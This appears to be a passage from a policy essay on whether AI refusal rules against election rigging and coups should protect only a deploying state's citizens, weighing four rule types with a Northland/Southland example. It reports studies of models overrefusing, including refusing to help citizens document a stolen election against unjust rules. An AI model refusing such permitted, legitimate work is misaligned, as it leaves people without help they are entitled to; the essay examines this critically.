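The other passage, on hacking, recommends rules against hacks that could enable a coup, including hacks against governments. It then considers governments that want to use AI for cyberattacks on foreign adversaries while making it hard to use at home or against allies. Because a model may have difficulty telling these cases apart, the report recommends that several people monitor and review its use.

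These distinctions follow from the report's purpose. A government that wants to seize power at home has to control its own population, so a ban on turning autonomous weapons against citizens deprives it of an especially useful tool. This doesn't imply that foreigners' lives matter less. But a developer who copied the distinction into a rule about elections would leave a large gap in the rule, because Northland could call Southland an adversary and ask for help with Southland's electoral register. The people reviewing the operation would probably all be Northlanders.

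Foreigners also have a stake in whether an AI refuses to help someone seize power at home. Forethought warns that whoever seized power in the country with the most advanced AI might eventually control the rest of the world. A strict domestic rule therefore protects Southlanders too, but only from domination that begins with such a seizure.

### Does an AI inherit a government's obligations?

An AI that works for Northland's government may take on the government's special obligations to Northlanders, depending on what kind of worker it most resembles.

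The most favourable comparison for letting an AI's refusal rules consider nationality is a soldier. Soldiers belong to the political community they defend, swear to serve it, and may risk their lives for compatriots when they would not for strangers. But even soldiers must refuse some orders, such as an order to shoot foreign prisoners, so their loyalty does not remove foreigners' protection.

Most AI models are more like hired contractors than compatriots. Suppose Northland's embassy hires a Southlander as a guard. The guard has no patriotic duty to Northland but should still protect its diplomats before other people, because that is the job. An AI can likewise give priority to the government it works for without being anyone's compatriot. But the job does not permit the guard or the AI to do what the employer has no right to do, and the same is true of a lawyer working for a client.

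An AI developer is more like a security firm with customers in many countries. If the firm helped one customer break the locks it had sold to another, it would betray the second customer, whatever their nationalities. Similarly, Southland's election office might be using a model to find errors in its voter register while Northland's agents ask the same model to corrupt it.

There is some support for the view that AI systems have duties to all these customers. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that participants overwhelmingly thought chatbots met the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, such as the loyalty a trustee owes to a beneficiary. Some argued that an AI has a network of such relationships rather than a single boss. On that view, the model has to consider more than Northland's instructions.

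A model that Northland's government builds solely for its own use is closer to the soldier. If the model also maintains Northland's electoral register, it would misuse a position of trust by deleting opposition voters, as a human official would. This is a reason for stricter rules at home, but the reason depends on the model's job. If Southland had given the model the same job, the model would have the same duty to Southland's voters. A developer can therefore recognise duties of office and still have a rule that ignores nationality.

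### The case for neutrality

Special obligations between compatriots are supposed to rest on things like a shared identity or gratitude for benefits received. An AI model has no citizenship and was not raised with the support of any country's welfare state. Its developer does benefit from its home country's laws and public services, but the developer can repay that debt by paying its taxes and helping to defend the country. As with human citizens, gratitude would not normally justify wronging outsiders.

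A rule that protects only the home electorate also works badly when developers in other countries adopt it. If ten countries each had one leading developer whose model protected only that country's voters, nine models could be used against each of those electorates, and all ten could be used against voters in countries without a developer. If all ten developers adopted a neutral rule, none of their models would help rig any of these elections. Each developer that adopts the neutral rule removes one source of help, even if others do not.

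It can also be hard to tell who counts as foreign. If a rule protects only Northlanders, an official who wants to delete Northland's voters can claim that the register is Southland's, or remove the addresses and call the names test data, and the model may be unable to check. Under a neutral rule, the official gains nothing by claiming that the register is Southland's, though other lies might still work, such as a claim that the voters are dead.

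Rulers can also use the label "foreign" on a larger scale. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses AI to attack their own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. A government could similarly call an opposition party a foreign influence operation, then ask an AI for help against it under a rule that permits action against foreigners.

A government can also use tools it developed for use abroad on its own citizens. The NSA's main job is foreign intelligence, but Irion recalls that Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, released evidence that the agency had worked with the company to wiretap Americans on a large scale. An AI system that can identify Southland's opposition supporters from purchased data can also identify Northland's if it is given data on people there.

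A government could reply that it would keep the foreign tool under separate control and log every use. That would help if outsiders could inspect the logs. But companies' contracts with governments often require them to keep no data, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to check. If a model refuses in both settings, the protection does not depend on anyone noticing that the government has started using the foreign tool at home.

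### The case against neutrality

The most serious objection is that neutral rules let private companies overrule elected governments. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about developers choosing the values of everyone's AI, because developers are a tiny, unrepresentative part of the world's population. If Northland's legislature has approved an operation after a proper debate, it may seem arrogant for a few engineers to forbid it.

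A company that refuses to help with an operation has not banned it, just as a printer who declines to produce a government's propaganda has not censored anyone. The government can still use its own staff. But this argument weakens as governments come to depend on AI. If the only three companies that supply capable models all refuse, and the government no longer employs people who could do the work, the companies have something close to a veto.

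The size of that veto should therefore depend on what the companies refuse. Northlanders have no right to delete Southland's voters, so a company that refuses to help is not overriding a decision that was theirs to make. But a government may properly decide whether to impose sanctions or criticise a foreign ruler, and a company that let its model refuse such work would be substituting its own foreign policy for the government's. Companies should keep their lists of forbidden acts short and publish them before the government signs a contract. This would also partly address the Washington judges' fear that overly constrained models might fail during an operation.

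Another objection is that rivals will not follow the same rules. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the Chinese military's efforts to use language models in its command and intelligence systems. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If a hostile government's AI will rig Southland's election, Northland may not want its own AI to refuse to rig it for the other side.

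But Northland has other ways to respond. It can warn Southland's election office, help it repair the register, and trace the attackers. A neutral rule permits all of these responses, and they leave Southland's voters with a real choice, which a second round of rigging would not. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention competition with foreign governments, but they use it to argue for AI that follows the law rather than for a ban on government AI. They think a narrow restriction lets a government adopt the technology without giving up all its safeguards.

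In some cases, defence is still not enough. Fabre's Intervener, for example, may be able to end an unjust war only by falsifying the aggressor's vote. A neutral ban on falsifying votes would stop the AI from helping, and if Fabre is right, this would sometimes be a moral loss. People could still carry out the operation themselves, though with delays and a risk of exposure.

The last objection is that an AI usually knows too little to judge legitimacy abroad. Walzer thought foreign officials should be modest about their understanding of another country's politics, and a model may have only a few paragraphs from one side to go on. Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval*, a test of how models respond to authoritarian requests, starts from the observation that such requests are rarely labelled as authoritarian. A general planning a coup, for example, will probably ask for help "restoring constitutional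 order".

An AI's ignorance is a good reason not to let it choose which foreign governments should be overthrown, but it is little reason for the AI to help delete voters from a register, because the AI can't rely on a justification it can't assess. It also needs to know little about Southland's history to recognise what is wrong with removing eligible people because of how they will vote.

### Four possible rules

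A developer could turn these considerations into at least four different rules.

- A **citizens-only rule** protects the citizens of the state that deploys the AI. Like the surveillance clauses in the military contracts, it is nationality-bound.
- A **methods rule** bans certain acts everywhere. The list might include deleting eligible voters, falsifying counts, running fake personas and overthrowing an elected government by force.
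- A **legitimacy rule** tells the AI to refuse whenever it judges that an act would illegitimately override people's political choices.
- A **legal rule** tells the AI to refuse whatever the applicable law forbids.

O'Keefe and colleagues defend a version of the legal rule, though they do not think law should be an AI's only constraint. They argue that in a republic, law is a more legitimate source of limits than developers' values, because elected representatives make it and courts can review it. Law is also usually clearer than morality, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. It is especially important for government AI, since legal immunities often make it hard to sue officials after they do something wrong.

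They illustrate this with a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by secretly withholding medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but may have nobody to sue if the warden is an AI, because the AI is not a legal person and the state is immune. An AI that refuses to break the law would prevent the injury. Southland's voters are in a similar position to the prisoner, since they can rarely sue Northland.

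### Whose law?

The legal rule cannot protect Southland's voters until someone decides which country's law applies. O'Keefe and colleagues assume for simplicity that their examples fall under American jurisdiction, and they leave open which laws an AI should have to follow.

If the law is Northland's, the argument from legitimacy does not extend to Southlanders, who had no say in making it. The law's content may also fail to protect them. American law on covert action, for instance, protects only American politics, so an AI that followed only that law would in practice apply a rule that depends on nationality, even if nationality appeared nowhere in its instructions.

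It would also be hard for the AI to know what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule, but point out that many legal limits on the executive never come before a court. Limits on covert action are an example, as the lawsuit by General Schneider's family showed. An American president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require government AI to refuse to follow such an interpretation, but don't settle the question.

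An AI that followed Southland's law would refuse to make the deletions, because Southland surely forbids tampering with its own register. But the same AI would also have to obey a dictator's ban on criticising the dictator. A commenter on O'Keefe's earlier forum post *Law-Following AI 3* objects that in the 1940s a law-following AI would have handed Jews over to the Nazis, and that it would cooperate fully with Russian forces seizing Ukrainian territory. The second example is not quite fair, since Ukrainian and international law both forbid the seizure, but it does show that what the AI does depends greatly on which authority it recognises.

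A refusal rule based on a treaty need not favor one country over another. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy AI agents that generally follow instructions but refuse to breach a designated treaty. The treaty could, for example, bar these agents from supporting coups against governments that are "democratically elected or simply incumbent". A ban covering elected governments would protect self-government, but extending it to every incumbent would also protect a general who had just seized power.

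Such a treaty would be the most even-handed version of the legal rule, because countries would accept the same limits in return for the same protection. But a government that wants to subvert its neighbours can refuse to sign. Irion also notes that most international agreements have exceptions for national security, and Northland would give that reason. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies or individuals.

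### Six requests

The table applies each rule to six requests. It assumes that the AI works for Northland, and that Northland's law, like American law, permits authorised covert action abroad but not at home. "Help" means only that the rule gives no reason to refuse.

| Request | Citizens-only rule | Methods rule | Legitimacy rule | Legal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete opposition voters from Northland's register | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
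| Delete opposition voters from Southland's register | Help | Refuse | Refuse | Northland's law: help if authorised. Southland's law: refuse. |
| Run fake Southland personas during Southland's election | Help | Refuse | Refuse, unless the cause seems good enough | Northland's law: help if authorised. Southland's law: probably refuse. |
| Openly broadcast true information to Southland's voters | Help | Help | Help | Northland's law: help. Southland's law: refuse if it bans foreign campaigning. |
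| Help citizens of a dictatorship document a stolen election | Help | Help | Help, if there is good evidence of fraud | Northland's law: help. The dictatorship's law: probably refuse. |
| Analyse rumours of a coup in Southland | Help | Help | Help, unless the user seems to be involved | Help, if the information was lawfully obtained |

All four rules forbid the domestic purge. They differ when the register belongs to Southland, because the citizens-only rule and Northland's law then allow the deletions. The citizens-only rule also gives an odd result if some Southlanders are also Northland citizens. If 500 of the 200,000 voters were dual nationals, the AI would have to leave those 500 on the register but could delete the other 199,500.

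Fake personas are a harder case. Somin would allow lies if nothing else could stop Ruritania from adopting slavery, and an AI with a legitimacy rule might agree. An AI following the methods rule would refuse even then. That rule also needs careful wording to distinguish a dissident who writes under a false name to avoid arrest from an intelligence officer who pretends to be 5,000 Southlanders and so gives voters a false picture of what their neighbours think.

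The legitimacy rule is attractive because it allows exceptions for good causes, but people can lie to get those exceptions. Suppose an AI receives 1,000 requests to interfere secretly in foreign elections, each claiming an emergency, and only ten of the claims are true. If the AI recognises nine of the true claims and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones, it helps with nine justified operations and 99 unjustified ones. Making exceptions would do more good than harm only if the good done by the average justified operation were more than 11 times the harm done by the average unjustified one. These figures are invented, but when most claims are false, even an AI that judges them fairly well will often help the wrong people.

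A model may also be biased when it judges legitimacy. Leanings like those Chupilkin found could affect whose emergency it considers real. O'Keefe and colleagues discussed a related problem at the workshop on law-following AI. If a model learned during training that men commit more violent crime, it might refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman. Similarly, a legitimacy rule could come to depend on nationality without anyone intending it, if the model treated a user's country as evidence of bad motives.

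Open broadcasts cause less disagreement, since they leave the choice to the voters. Only a refusal rule based on Southland's law might forbid them. Some democracies restrict foreign campaigning for defensible reasons, so an AI could reasonably tell Northland's officials about such a law. But if the AI always obeyed such laws, any ruler could stop it from helping with broadcasts by banning foreign news.

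An AI that refuses too readily could hinder people trying to document a stolen election. Citizens might photograph the results posted at each polling station and ask an AI to compare them with the official totals, but a dictator could make this a crime. *Blind Refusal*, from Philosophy of Computing, reports on more than 23,000 responses that 18 models gave to people who wanted to get around various rules. The models overwhelmingly refused to help, even when the rule was plainly unjust or the authority behind it had no valid claim to obedience. They often suggested using official channels instead, which is poor advice when the officials have stolen the election. If models treat election rules the same way, AI systems that are supposed to prevent power grabs could unintentionally protect a ruler who falsifies a count.

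The methods rule works better here because comparing published results involves no falsification or deception. The AI does not have to decide beforehand whether the election was stolen. If the official totals are correct, the analysis will help show that too.

Rumours of a coup pose a different problem because the same analysis can help either side. A government could use a list of officers who might join the plotters to warn Southland or to recruit those officers. The request for the list may look innocent, but a later question, such as how much money each officer would need, reveals the purpose. Forethought observes that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions, and recommends that AI projects log activity and compare it with the user's official duties. The AI should therefore help with the initial analysis, but a developer without access to the logs has little chance of catching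 later misuse.

### Combining the rules

The methods rule gives the best answers in the table, but a developer can combine it with parts of the others. The AI could refuse to help with the listed methods everywhere. It could also refuse more than this because of the law or its own judgement, but neither could permit it to help with those methods. It could have extra duties in any public office it fills. The AI would then refuse to help even in the rare case where falsifying a foreign vote is justified. This seems acceptable, since the AI cannot reliably recognise that case and people can still act without it.

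Somebody must also decide what the listed methods mean in unclear cases. For example, deleting voters who moved abroad ten years ago from the register could be routine maintenance or a way to remove opponents. Forethought considers three approaches and finds a danger in each. If the AI follows what the people who wrote its rules privately intended, those people gain too much power. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, people will look for loopholes. Forethought therefore recommends testing models on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before anyone relies on the models. To check whether nationality affects the answers, testers could give the model a domestic and a foreign version of each case. If it will remove emigrants from Southland's register but not from Northland's, the developer should find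 out whether the two countries' election laws explain the difference.
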